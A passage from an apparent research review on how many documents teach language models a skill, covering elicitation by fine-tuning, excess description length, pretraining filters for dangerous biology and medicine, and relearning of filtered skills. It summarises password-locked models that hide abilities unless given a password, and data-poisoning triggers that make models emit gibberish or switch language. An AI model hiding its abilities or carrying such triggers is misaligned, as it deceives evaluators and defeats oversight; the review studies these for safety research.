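Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one document, and adding up these estimates can badly underestimate the effect of removing a group. Suppose 100 pages state the same fact and any 50 of them would be enough to teach it. Removing one page changes almost nothing, so each page's influence is near zero and so is their sum, even though removing all 100 could erase the fact. The tiny score for the line from *Anna Karenina* probably has the same cause. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also reports that redundant documents make attribution less accurate. If a skill has a sharp threshold, as in the experiments by Gu and colleagues, removing a group could push the data below that threshold, which a formula based on small changes can't predict.

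The scores also depend on the checkpoint. If a model learns a fact early and predicts it almost perfectly by the end of training, the gradients for that fact are small by then, even for the documents that taught it. This may be one reason TrackStar found fewer passages stating the most common facts. An older method, TracIn, adds up the scores from several checkpoints, which partly avoids the problem but requires computing gradients at each one.

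Newer methods change what researchers measure or how they calculate it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids the curvature matrix by adjusting a model in two opposite directions for a given output, then ranking training examples by how much their loss differs between the two adjusted models. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures influence on a concept inside the model instead of on an answer's exact wording. According to *Under the Influence*, this finds the examples behind a particular trait more directly, while the standard method tends to find text on the general topic. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces parts of the network to training data, then changes the data to test whether those parts develop differently.

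*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution methods by whether they improve decisions about pretraining data. It also warns that the examples that influenced a model most in the past may not be the best ones to train on next. A useful test for counting documents would be to delete the 100, 1,000 and 10,000 top-ranked documents for a skill, retrain each time, and compare the results with random deletions of the same size. The study of 15 grammatical phenomena made this comparison for only one group size, 60,000 sentences.

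## Teaching or bringing out a skill with a few examples after pretraining

Some skills appear only after developers fine-tune a pretrained model on a small set of examples. Suppose a model gives useless advice on repairing clocks until someone fine-tunes it on 20 examples of good advice. It may have learned the skill from those 20 examples, or it may have learned it from the 500 clock documents in its pretraining corpus, and the 20 examples only taught it to answer such questions with instructions. Researchers call the second case elicitation, which means bringing out an ability a model already has, by prompting or light fine-tuning. The skill took 20 documents in the first case and 520 in the second, so we can't interpret a count of fine-tuning examples without knowing what the model had already learned.

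### A thousand good answers

An influential early argument for elicitation came from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves, keeping to one style. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models from early 2023:

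| Compared with | LIMA preferred | Tie | Other model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI's DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Google's Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

People preferred the LLaMA model fine-tuned on far fewer but more carefully chosen examples to Alpaca, the same model fine-tuned on 52,000. In tests with a smaller LLaMA, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, while more examples alone did little. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

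The model's conversations support this view. It could hold a coherent conversation even though none of the 1,000 examples was a dialogue, and adding just 30 dialogues made its conversations much better. It could also handle unfamiliar requests. Zhou and colleagues rated 20 answers to prompts unlike any in the training set, and judged 45% excellent and 20% failures. In a general sample of 50 answers, 50% were excellent and 12% were failures.

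But people's preferences depend partly on how an answer reads, and Zhou and colleagues didn't try to teach LLaMA anything it clearly lacked, so their study can't show that fine-tuning is unable to teach new skills. The model was also trained on each of the thousand examples five to ten times, because they chose a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs. That amounts to 5,000 to 10,000 exposures to answers in the desired style.

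### One problem and many attempts

Reinforcement learning seems to need even fewer examples. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of the answers that earned a reward. Developers usually use large collections of problems, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only one in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one, and better than larger datasets.

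In reinforcement learning, a single problem gives the model more than one exposure, because the model trains on every attempt it makes. The model generates these attempts itself, so training mostly strengthens methods it already uses some of the time. Mathematics problems contain hardly any chemistry, so a model trained on them must have learned its chemistry earlier. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the contribution of reinforcement learning as "a few decisions the base model would not make", where the base model is the one produced by pretraining.

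Some models improve even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. A model can't learn to solve problems from such rewards, but they may lead it to make more frequent use of a method it learned in pretraining. The results of training on one problem may therefore depend heavily on the base model. A model could improve a lot if its pretraining data included many worked solutions, but might not improve at all if the data included few.

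### How many bits the examples add

A test score alone can't show whether fine-tuning taught a model a skill or brought out one it already had, because the model can score zero before fine-tuning in either case. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes measuring how much information a model takes from its fine-tuning data.

Imagine a sender and a receiver who have identical copies of a model and the same list of *n* questions, but only the sender has the answers. The sender transmits each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an answer costs as many bits as the model's loss on it, measured with base-2 logarithms. Both people then train their copies on that answer and go on to the next question. Let ℓᵢ be the cost of answer *i*, and let *L* be the average cost of answers to new questions after training has finished. The excess description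 length is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*)

Some answers had a loss above *L* because the model had not yet learned what it would know by the end of training. The sum therefore measures how much the model learned that also helps it answer new questions.

For example, suppose each question has four equally likely options, so a model that guesses needs 2 bits per answer. Two models train on 1,000 questions and both finish at 0.1 bits per answer. The first drops from 2 bits to 0.1 after five questions, so its EDL is 5 × 1.9 = 9.5 bits. The second falls in a straight line over all 1,000 questions, so its average excess is 0.95 bits and its EDL is 950 bits. The two models start and finish with the same scores, but the second took in 100 times as much information as the first. The first model probably already had the subject knowledge and only had to learn how to respond.

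But a low EDL doesn't prove this, because a new rule can also be simple. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German after a trigger from fewer than 100 examples, although it can't have known the trigger in advance. EDL also poorly measures how many arbitrary facts a model has learned. If a model memorizes the birth dates of 1,000 invented people, it still can't predict anyone else's, so its EDL on questions about new people stays near zero.

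*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models and tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example often brought out a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the models already knew about the task.

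Researchers can also limit how much a model can store during fine-tuning. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, they froze almost all of the parameters and trained a few chosen at random. Training only 10 to 100 parameters achieved as much as half of the improvement from training them all, and training thousands to tens of thousands achieved 95%. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 of them can hold at most 1,600 bits, which is about the amount of information in Allen-Zhu and Li's facts about 34 invented people. A broad new skill seems unlikely to fit in so little space, so the frozen parameters must already have contained most of it.

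### Abilities hidden on purpose

To check whether a few examples can bring out an ability, researchers need a model that certainly has it but doesn't show it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes making one by fine-tuning a model to perform normally when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, the model appears to lack the ability, but fine-tuning on a few good examples brings it out.

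*The Elicitation Game* compares fine-tuning with other methods of elicitation on password-locked models and on models whose abilities researchers had hidden more thoroughly by disrupting the internal states involved. Fine-tuning worked best overall. On multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt brought out both kinds of hidden ability, but steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal states, did not.

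These experiments may make elicitation look easier than it usually is. The researchers had hidden the ability by fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may easily undo that. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of such changes as a "wrapper" around an ability that remains intact. An ability that a model never learned to express might take more examples to bring out. A complementary control is to teach the model a permuted version of a rule, which it can't have learned before, and count the examples needed.

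### Skills from after the cut-off date

A model trained only on old text allows the opposite test, because its training data contains no examples of skills invented later. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text included books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals, but no programming languages, since digital computers did not exist. They also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web pages.

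Levine and colleagues then tested pairs of old-text and web-text models of increasing size on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises. The prompt included a few Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every exercise. The old-text models solved some exercises, but far fewer than the web-text models, and they improved only slowly with more training compute.

Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one exercise, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. It could have learned about ciphers and subtraction from books published before 1931, so this success probably relied on earlier knowledge. Some successes may also have been luck, since the model had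 a hundred attempts.

Some newer text got into the corpus by mistake, so the model knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. But any stray text about computers would have made the exercises easier, so the newer text doesn't explain the poor results.

A much larger number of examples can teach such a model some programming. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned the 1930 model on 100,000 records of AI agents fixing software bugs. The model then solved an average of 20 (4.5%) of the 446 problems used from SWE-bench Verified, a test made up of real problems from software projects. A model pretrained on web text solved 5.8% after the same training. This difference is about as large as the uncertainty in the results, so the web text may not have helped.

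Pretraining on much more code seems to make a large difference. *SWE-smith* fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder, a model already specialized in programming, on 5,016 records of the same kind. It solved 40.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, nine times the 1930 model's rate, after fine-tuning on about a twentieth as many examples. The Qwen model is also about two and a half times larger, and the two tests didn't use exactly the same problems, so the whole difference can't be attributed to earlier training on code.

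Small modern datasets also seem to teach models trained on old text little about the modern world. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text ends in 1913 needed 1.30 times as many bits per character to encode text from after the cut-off as text from before it. The ratio was the same after fine-tuning on LIMA, a small modern dataset. This is only weak evidence, because fine-tuning also made the model much worse at predicting text from both periods.

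A new programming language is an easier case, since the model already knows others. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) describes experiments with Gleam and MoonBit, two languages for which models had almost no training data. The researchers either continued pretraining on program files and documentation, or fine-tuned models on task descriptions paired with solutions. In MoonBit, a further-pretrained model with 8 billion parameters scored 36.8% on a version of HumanEval, and a fine-tuned model with 32 billion scored 34.8%. On a harder test, they scored 19.9% and 13.0% respectively.

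The researchers conclude that further pretraining works better than fine-tuning for new programming languages, but they also had much more data for it, with 13.7 million tokens of MoonBit compared with 0.5 million for fine-tuning. Pretraining can use any program file, while fine-tuning requires someone to write a matching description. At 1,000 tokens per document, the pretraining data would be about 14,000 documents. After training on it, the model solved only roughly a third of some short exercises, even with the programming skill it already had.

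### Teaching new facts and rules with generated text

Fine-tuning is also a slow way to teach new facts. Models learn examples that contain new facts more slowly than examples that match what they already know, and learning the new facts can lead them to give more false answers to other questions. One possible reason is that training on new facts teaches the model to state things its earlier training doesn't support, so it may learn to answer confidently even when it doesn't know the answer.

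A fine-tuning set often states each fact only once or a few times, but models in the biography experiments needed tens of exposures in varied wording to recall a fact. Developers can supply the missing exposures by having a language model write many texts about the same material. Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026) did this in *SIEVE* with rules that a model has to apply. In one task, a model calculates the price of a shopping cart under 30 discount rules, and the researchers started with the written rules and just three sample questions.

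One method splits the text into separate rules and has a model choose sets of rules that go together. A model then writes a question for each set, and another check determines which rules the question requires. The model answers the question with those rules in its prompt, and training then teaches it to give the same answer without them. It learns from the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each position, which carry more information than the chosen token alone.

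Asawa and colleagues generated up to 16,000 questions in this way. The trained 8-billion-parameter model roughly matched or exceeded its own performance with the rules in the prompt. The same was true for basketball trading regulations and for translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers and little written material. Performance improved with more generated questions, and training on only the three original questions worked less well.

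The three questions mainly showed the format, so we can't infer much from them about how much text the model needed. If every generated question about shopping uses at least one of the 30 rules, then over two epochs of 16,000 questions the model sees each rule more than 1,000 times on average. Variety also mattered, and fine-tuned models kept choosing nearly the same sets of rules, so Asawa and colleagues had a base model choose them to cover more combinations.

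False information was harder to teach. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a 6.9-billion-parameter model to know less about dangerous biology. They had already filtered much of this material out of its training data and hoped that false documents would make the model harder to retrain. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite 24,453 biology documents in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in high-school biology. They mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of training, which covered 50 billion tokens.

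The false documents made the model slightly slower to learn the real material later, but gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Filtered models often scored higher on questions about dangerous biology after training on the false documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even incorrect text made the models familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess on multiple-choice questions. If so, the higher scores don't mean the models learned true facts from false documents.

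An earlier small experiment at Anthropic had changed a model's beliefs with generated documents. O'Brien and colleagues think their own attempt failed partly because Claude rewrote each document separately, without a consistent false account to follow, so two documents could replace the same true statement with different errors. If so, 24,000 documents might give the model only a few exposures to any particular false claim, and some of the documents would contradict each other. To tell whether a model holds a false belief deeply, researchers would need to ask about the belief's consequences as well as the belief itself.

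### From 100 examples to almost 10,000

The gains from fine-tuning can also build gradually over thousands of examples. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, taught a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to work from long documents. They changed the names and numbers in public documents so that memorized knowledge would not help, then had a larger model write questions and answers about the altered documents. They kept only the questions that the larger model answered much better with the document than without it.

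The test, CL-bench, has 1,899 tasks that require a model to learn rules or facts from a document and apply them. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement. The number of training steps in this table follows from three epochs in batches of 32:

| Training examples | Approximate training steps | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.7% |
| 100 | 9 | 16.0% |
| 1,000 | 94 | 20.2% |
| 9,625 | 902 | 22.8% |

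The first 1,000 examples gave about 70% of the total improvement, but the score was still rising at 9,625, so the model had not learned all it could at any size in this range. Training was also much shorter on the smaller datasets, and more epochs might have improved those results. The curve therefore doesn't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training steps.

Much of what the model learned seems to be a general way of using documents. Fine-tuning raised its pass rate from 17.5% to 31.1% on tasks with fictional or unclear sources, even though all the training documents came from real sources. Its score on one set of abstract puzzles also rose by 16 points. Its knowledge hardly changed, and its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 20.9% to 18.7%.

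The wording and reasoning in the answers mattered as well as their number. When different models wrote answers to the same questions, the final score ranged from 19.7% to 22.8%, and the model that did best on the test produced the worst training answers. Reinforcement learning without these answers reached only 16.9%, while adding it after fine-tuning raised the score to 24.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model must already meet most of a task's requirements some of the time before rewards can guide it.

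### Combining skills in new ways

If a model had to see every combination of skills, it would need too many examples, since there are 166,650 ways to choose three skills from 101. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested whether a model can learn a general ability to combine skills. The skills included using a metaphor and reasoning about what someone else believes. Each test named several skills and a topic, and the model had to show all the skills in a very short text, with a limit of two sentences for three skills.

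They divided the skills by category. The training combinations used 53 literary and rhetorical skills, while the tests used 48 others, such as logic and common sense, and new topics. GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the results, and Zhao and colleagues confirmed the main findings with a different grader. For LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, the success rates on combinations of the 48 test skills were:

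| Fine-tuning texts | Number of texts | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| One skill each | 4,077 | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| One or two skills each | 10,354 | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| One to three skills each | 13,957 | 78% | 37% | 9% |

The texts with a single skill covered all 101 skills, so the model had practised the test skills separately. This practice hardly improved its ability to combine three of them. Training on texts that combined only other skills raised its success rate to 37%. Mistral-7B, a smaller model, improved from 8% to 49% with the same data. All the versions trained for 4,000 steps, so those with larger datasets did not train for longer.

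The models probably learned the separate skills mostly in pretraining, since each skill has its own Wikipedia article. They learned from the examples how to use several skills at once, and this carried over to skills from other categories and to larger combinations, though they still rarely succeeded with four skills.

Examples that combined more skills were also more useful. Zhao and colleagues trained one model on about 10,000 texts that each showed one or two skills, and another on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which showed three. The model trained on the smaller set did considerably better on combinations of every size, including pairs.

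## What filters remove and what the missed documents still teach

If a model can learn something from a few hundred documents, a developer who wants to prevent this has to remove nearly every document on the subject. Nobody can read billions of documents, so developers use a filter, a program that selects which documents to keep. O'Brien and colleagues built one to keep dangerous biology out of their 6.9-billion-parameter models and describe each stage in detail.

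### From keyword list to classifier

The first stage was a list of keywords. A language model picked out technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the subject, and the researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology. This left 6,178 terms, and the program flagged any document that contained at least two of them. Looking up words requires very little computation, but a list can't account for context. This one included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which also appear in plenty of harmless text.

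The second stage was a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It was run only on the documents the list had flagged, and it estimated the probability that each was about dangerous biology. The filter removed those above a chosen threshold. The list alone removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. With a threshold of 50%, the two stages together removed only 0.9%, so most of what the list caught was probably harmless. Building and running both stages took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

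A lower threshold removes more harmless documents but also reduces the miss rate, the share of documents on a topic that the filter misses.

### How many documents get through

Suppose that a corpus has 10 billion documents and that 0.2% of them, or 20 million, are about the topic:

| Miss rate | Documents left in the corpus |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000,000 |
| 2% | 400,000 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 |
| 0.001% | 200 |

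A filter that misses one in a thousand of the 20 million documents it should remove still leaves 20,000, which is 80 times the 250 that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger. To leave fewer than 250, it would have to miss fewer than one in 80,000.

But those 20,000 documents cover a whole field. If the field consists of 50,000 facts and each document states ten of them, the model sees each fact four times on average, fewer than Lu and Zhang's small models needed. The exposures would be uneven in practice, so the model might learn the best-known facts and miss most of the others. A narrow behaviour that every leftover document demonstrates would get all 20,000 exposures. This may partly explain why filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

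Improving a filter also has diminishing returns. By Marosi and Antal's thinning relation, the odds of a right answer are proportional to *f* + τ, where *f* is now the miss rate and τ is the corpus support. If τ is 0.015, as in their stronger chess models, cutting the miss rate from 10% to 2% divides the odds by 3.3. Cutting it from 0.1% to zero lowers them by only 6%, because by then nearly all the remaining ability comes from documents on other subjects.

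Image-generating models show a similar limit. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained only on pictures that a safety classifier had passed still produced 16.6% unsafe output. The strictest available filter discarded another 14.7% of the pictures that one labeller had rated safe, but lowered the unsafe share of output only to 13.6%. Most of the unsafe output therefore probably didn't come from pictures that the first filter had missed.

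### Why miss rates are hard to measure

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but that figure doesn't measure how many relevant web pages the list misses. Most of the relevant documents were scientific papers, or versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. About 1,000 were web pages, but the researchers had selected them from pages the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any.

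A classifier that does well on a test set can also be a poor filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless ones. The best method on these generated documents was to give the same model written rules and ask it to flag violations. But when they used it as a second step after a smaller fine-tuned classifier, filtering slightly raised the trained model's score on questions about such weapons. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the generated ones.

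### What a filtered model knows

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the remaining text after filtering to keep the total the same. They then asked the models questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Other models could answer about a third of the original questions by comparing the answer options alone, so the researchers removed those questions. In a second version of the test, the model scored each answer separately and could not compare them. Guessing would give 25% on both versions. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

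| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The strong filter, which used the keyword list throughout, removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the last stage. It hardly affected the model's general ability. When the model scored each answer separately, its accuracy on the filtered subject fell to chance. When it could see all the options, it kept more than half of its advantage over guessing, perhaps because it could still rule out unlikely answers.

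The strong filter probably missed many relevant documents. At the 50% threshold, the two-stage filter flagged about 3.9 million of the 410 million pretraining documents. If those were the relevant ones and the list missed 2% of them, about 79,000 got through. This rough estimate suggests that tens of thousands of scattered documents don't necessarily teach a model this size much about a field. The documents the filter missed each contained at most one listed term, so they were probably less technical than those it caught. The unfiltered model didn't know much either, since the researchers stopped adding training data once it could answer half of the original questions.

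Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter lowered a model's score on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. The two studies used different models, filters and questions, so we can't tell from their results which filter missed less.

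Filtering does not stop a model from using facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions about biology papers, choosing questions that a non-expert would find hard without the paper's abstract and trivial with it. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A search tool could also supply the missing facts, although anyone with access to the tool could look them up directly. Circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful text, made models worse at using the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with circuit breaking.

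### Removing tokens instead of documents

Much of what a model learns about a subject may come from passing mentions in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford studied this with medicine, using educational web pages and models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their document classifier marked 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were about medicine. Of all the pages, 77% contained at least one medical token, so removing the marked pages would leave medical text on most of the rest.

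They therefore trained another classifier to label individual tokens and tried two ways of filtering them. Masking keeps medical tokens in the text but excludes them from the loss, as in target thinning. Removal also excludes them from the loss, and it replaces each one with a placeholder so the model never reads it. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed predictions of biology papers less than document filtering did when both raised the loss on medical text by the same amount.

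To compare filters across model sizes, Rathi and Radford calculated a slowdown in compute, the amount of calculation used in training. They first plotted the loss of unfiltered models on medical text against their training compute. The loss *L* falls roughly as a power of compute *C*:

*L* = *k* *C*^(−α)

For a filtered model trained with compute *C*_f, they measured the loss *L*_f on the same text. They then used the curve to find the smaller amount of compute, *C*_b, that would give an unfiltered model the same loss. The slowdown is *C*_f/*C*_b. If *L*_u is the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the full *C*_f, the power law gives

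slowdown = (*L*_f / *L*_u)^(1/α)

Because α is small, a moderate increase in loss produces a large slowdown. If α were 0.05, a loss 19% higher would mean a slowdown of about 30-fold, and a loss 56% higher would mean about 7,000-fold. Rathi and Radford found similar slowdowns in their largest models, 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal.

The slowdowns can be converted to model sizes. Training tokens grew in proportion to parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. At a slowdown of 30, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on filtered data predicts medical text about as well as one with 330 million trained on unfiltered data. At a slowdown of 7,000, it is comparable to one with about 22 million. That is smaller than the smallest model in the series, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the measurements.

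The measure also favours token filtering, because it directly changes how the model is trained to predict medical words. But other tests confirm that the models lacked medical knowledge. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance. The filters differed more clearly in written answers, such as those to a question about how adults get botulism. The model trained on filtered documents correctly described food poisoning but named the wrong germs, while the model trained with masked tokens attributed botulism to bullying and social media.

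It could be hard to train a model to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token-filtered models could still recognize medical text but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Developers might therefore struggle to train such a model to refuse questions about one filtered subject and answer questions about another.

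The filter also has to run from the start. In models with up to 521 million parameters, delaying it until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Later training on other text evidently didn't erase everything the models had already learned.

### What labelling errors cost

Even Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. To see how much errors matter, they added more by reversing each of its decisions with probability *r*. If *a* = 0.89 is the classifier's accuracy, a final label is right when the classifier was right and its decision stayed the same, or when it was wrong and the reversal corrected it. The error rate is therefore

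1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − (1 − *a*)*r*

Reversing 10% of the decisions raises it from 11% to about 19%.

The first small increases in error made filtering much less effective, while later increases did little harm. We would expect this if the proportional change in the remaining medical text matters most. Letting through 2% of that text instead of 1% doubles the amount the model can learn from, but letting through 51% instead of 50% increases it by only 2%.

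Random reversals spread errors evenly, but a real classifier may consistently miss one kind of text, such as slang or a particular branch of medicine. A model could train on nearly everything written about that branch, even if the overall miss rate was low. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that suppresses medical knowledge, leaves open how much such gaps matter.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a more aggressive threshold. Suppose this removes 99.9% of the medical text and half of everything else. A large enough model may still learn most of what it needs from the remaining non-medical text. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. With more aggressive filtering and enough scale, models came closer to the goal of being bad at medicine and good at everything else. However, aggressive filtering also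 made models of every size worse at predicting non-medical text. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the main drawback of aggressive filtering was lower scores on ordinary chemistry and biology.

### Filtering in larger models

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, because loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute in filtered models than in unfiltered ones. If the filtered loss falls as *C*^(−β), with β smaller than α, a filtered model matches an unfiltered one whose compute grows only as *C*^(β/α). The slowdown then grows as

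*C*^(1 − β/α)

For instance, if β is half of α, using 100 times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times larger, but the filtered model still improves as much as an unfiltered model would with ten times the compute. A growing slowdown therefore doesn't mean larger filtered models perform worse on the subject than smaller ones.

The prediction also assumes that the filtered models' curve keeps its shape. Rathi and Radford warn that it might not, because sufficiently capable models could learn dangerous skills from the few samples the filter misses, or from a few examples in the prompt. Filtering would then become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it.

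Several results support the concern that filtering works less well for larger models. If Gu and colleagues' measurements for rare facts also hold for text that a filter misses, the filter's miss rate would have to fall by a factor of 14 with each tenfold increase in model size to keep the model from learning the same facts. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were enough at every model size, even though they were a smaller share of the larger models' training data. Removing translations harmed Briakou and colleagues' larger model much less than their smaller one.

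By contrast, Marosi and Antal found that the deficit from missing examples grew as models improved, which fits Rathi and Radford's trend. The results may differ because the remaining text helps more in some cases than in others. Briakou and colleagues' larger model could still learn both languages from separate texts, while Rathi and Radford's token filter removed medical text wherever it appeared. A broad filter could therefore keep working at model sizes where a narrow one fails.

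These experiments don't establish how much missed documents teach models of the size that companies now sell. Rathi and Radford stopped at 1.8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size. A better test would train much larger models on data with a known number of missed documents and vary that number independently of model size. Accurate labels may also be harder to get for the largest models. Rathi and Radford's labels came partly from a model far more capable than the ones they trained, but developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to label their data.

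### What developers disclose

Developers now often say they filter training data, but give few details. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI reported using safety classifiers and its moderation software to help keep out harmful or sensitive content. For gpt-oss, two downloadable models released the same year, it reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material to remove harmful text, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

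*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. By the thinning relation, halving a skill's examples at most halves the odds of a right answer, so this cut alone probably had a modest effect.

The descriptions from 2026 are no more specific. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data for the EU's AI Act lists "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering" for public datasets. OpenAI also says that changing the composition of the pretraining data helped make the model better aligned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but does not name the subjects they targeted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive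 personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no leading developer had said precisely what it filtered, how much it removed or how it checked the results. Outsiders can't estimate how many documents on a topic a commercial model still trains on without knowing how many there were before filtering and what share the filter missed.

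## How much data restores a filtered or unlearned skill

A model pretrained on filtered data may still be trained on the missing material later. Its developer may fine-tune it on related documents, and anyone can train it further if its parameters are public. The filter's protection then depends on how much data the model needs to match an unfiltered one.

The relearning ratio is the number of tokens a model needs to reach a set level of a skill once the skill's data are available, divided by the number a model of the same size needs from scratch. If the skill's examples are equally common in both runs, the ratio also applies to examples. For instance, if a new model needed 500 clock documents to reach some level, a ratio of 1% would mean five documents. The calculation is the same for a filtered model, although it never learned the skill.

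### Returning the replies to check

Marosi and Antal measured this cost in the chess models that had never been trained to reply to check. They put the replies back into the loss and trained each model until it assigned 60% of its probability to legal moves when the king was in check. For the checkpoints with the lowest background loss, the upper bounds on the relearning cost ranged from 0.10% to 0.78%.

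A model with 64 million parameters needed about 110 million tokens, including nearly 8 million replies to check, to learn to reply to check from scratch. After training on 644 million tokens of chess without training on these replies, it needed only about 270,000 tokens, including 19,000 replies. This took two gradient steps, each using more than 9,000 replies. With batches a quarter as large, about 8,000 replies were enough.

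These figures exclude 50 preparatory steps. The saved checkpoints didn't include the optimizer's running averages, so the researchers first ran these steps to restore them and warm up the learning rate. Counting the tokens from those steps raises the figures to between 3.1% and 7.5%. The lower figures better measure how much of the skill's own data the models needed, because the preparatory steps included no examples of replying to check.

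A trained model might learn any new rule faster than an untrained one. Marosi and Antal tested this with a control rule, in which a fixed permutation replaced each reply to check with a different move and the model had to predict the replacement. Models starting from scratch needed about the same amount of data for both rules (within 6%). But models that had trained on the rest of the games needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the permuted rule as for the true one.

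The difference grew with the amount of earlier training. In one series with a 9.7-million-parameter model, the permuted rule took 1.6 times as many tokens as the true rule after 77 million tokens of chess and 12.7 times as many after 619 million. At the later checkpoint, relearning the true rule took 0.79% of the tokens needed to learn it from scratch, so the permuted rule took about 10%. General chess training had therefore reduced the tokens needed for even an arbitrary rule about tenfold. The further 13-fold reduction for the true rule presumably comes from what the other games had taught the model about replying to check.

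### Why the cost falls as a model improves

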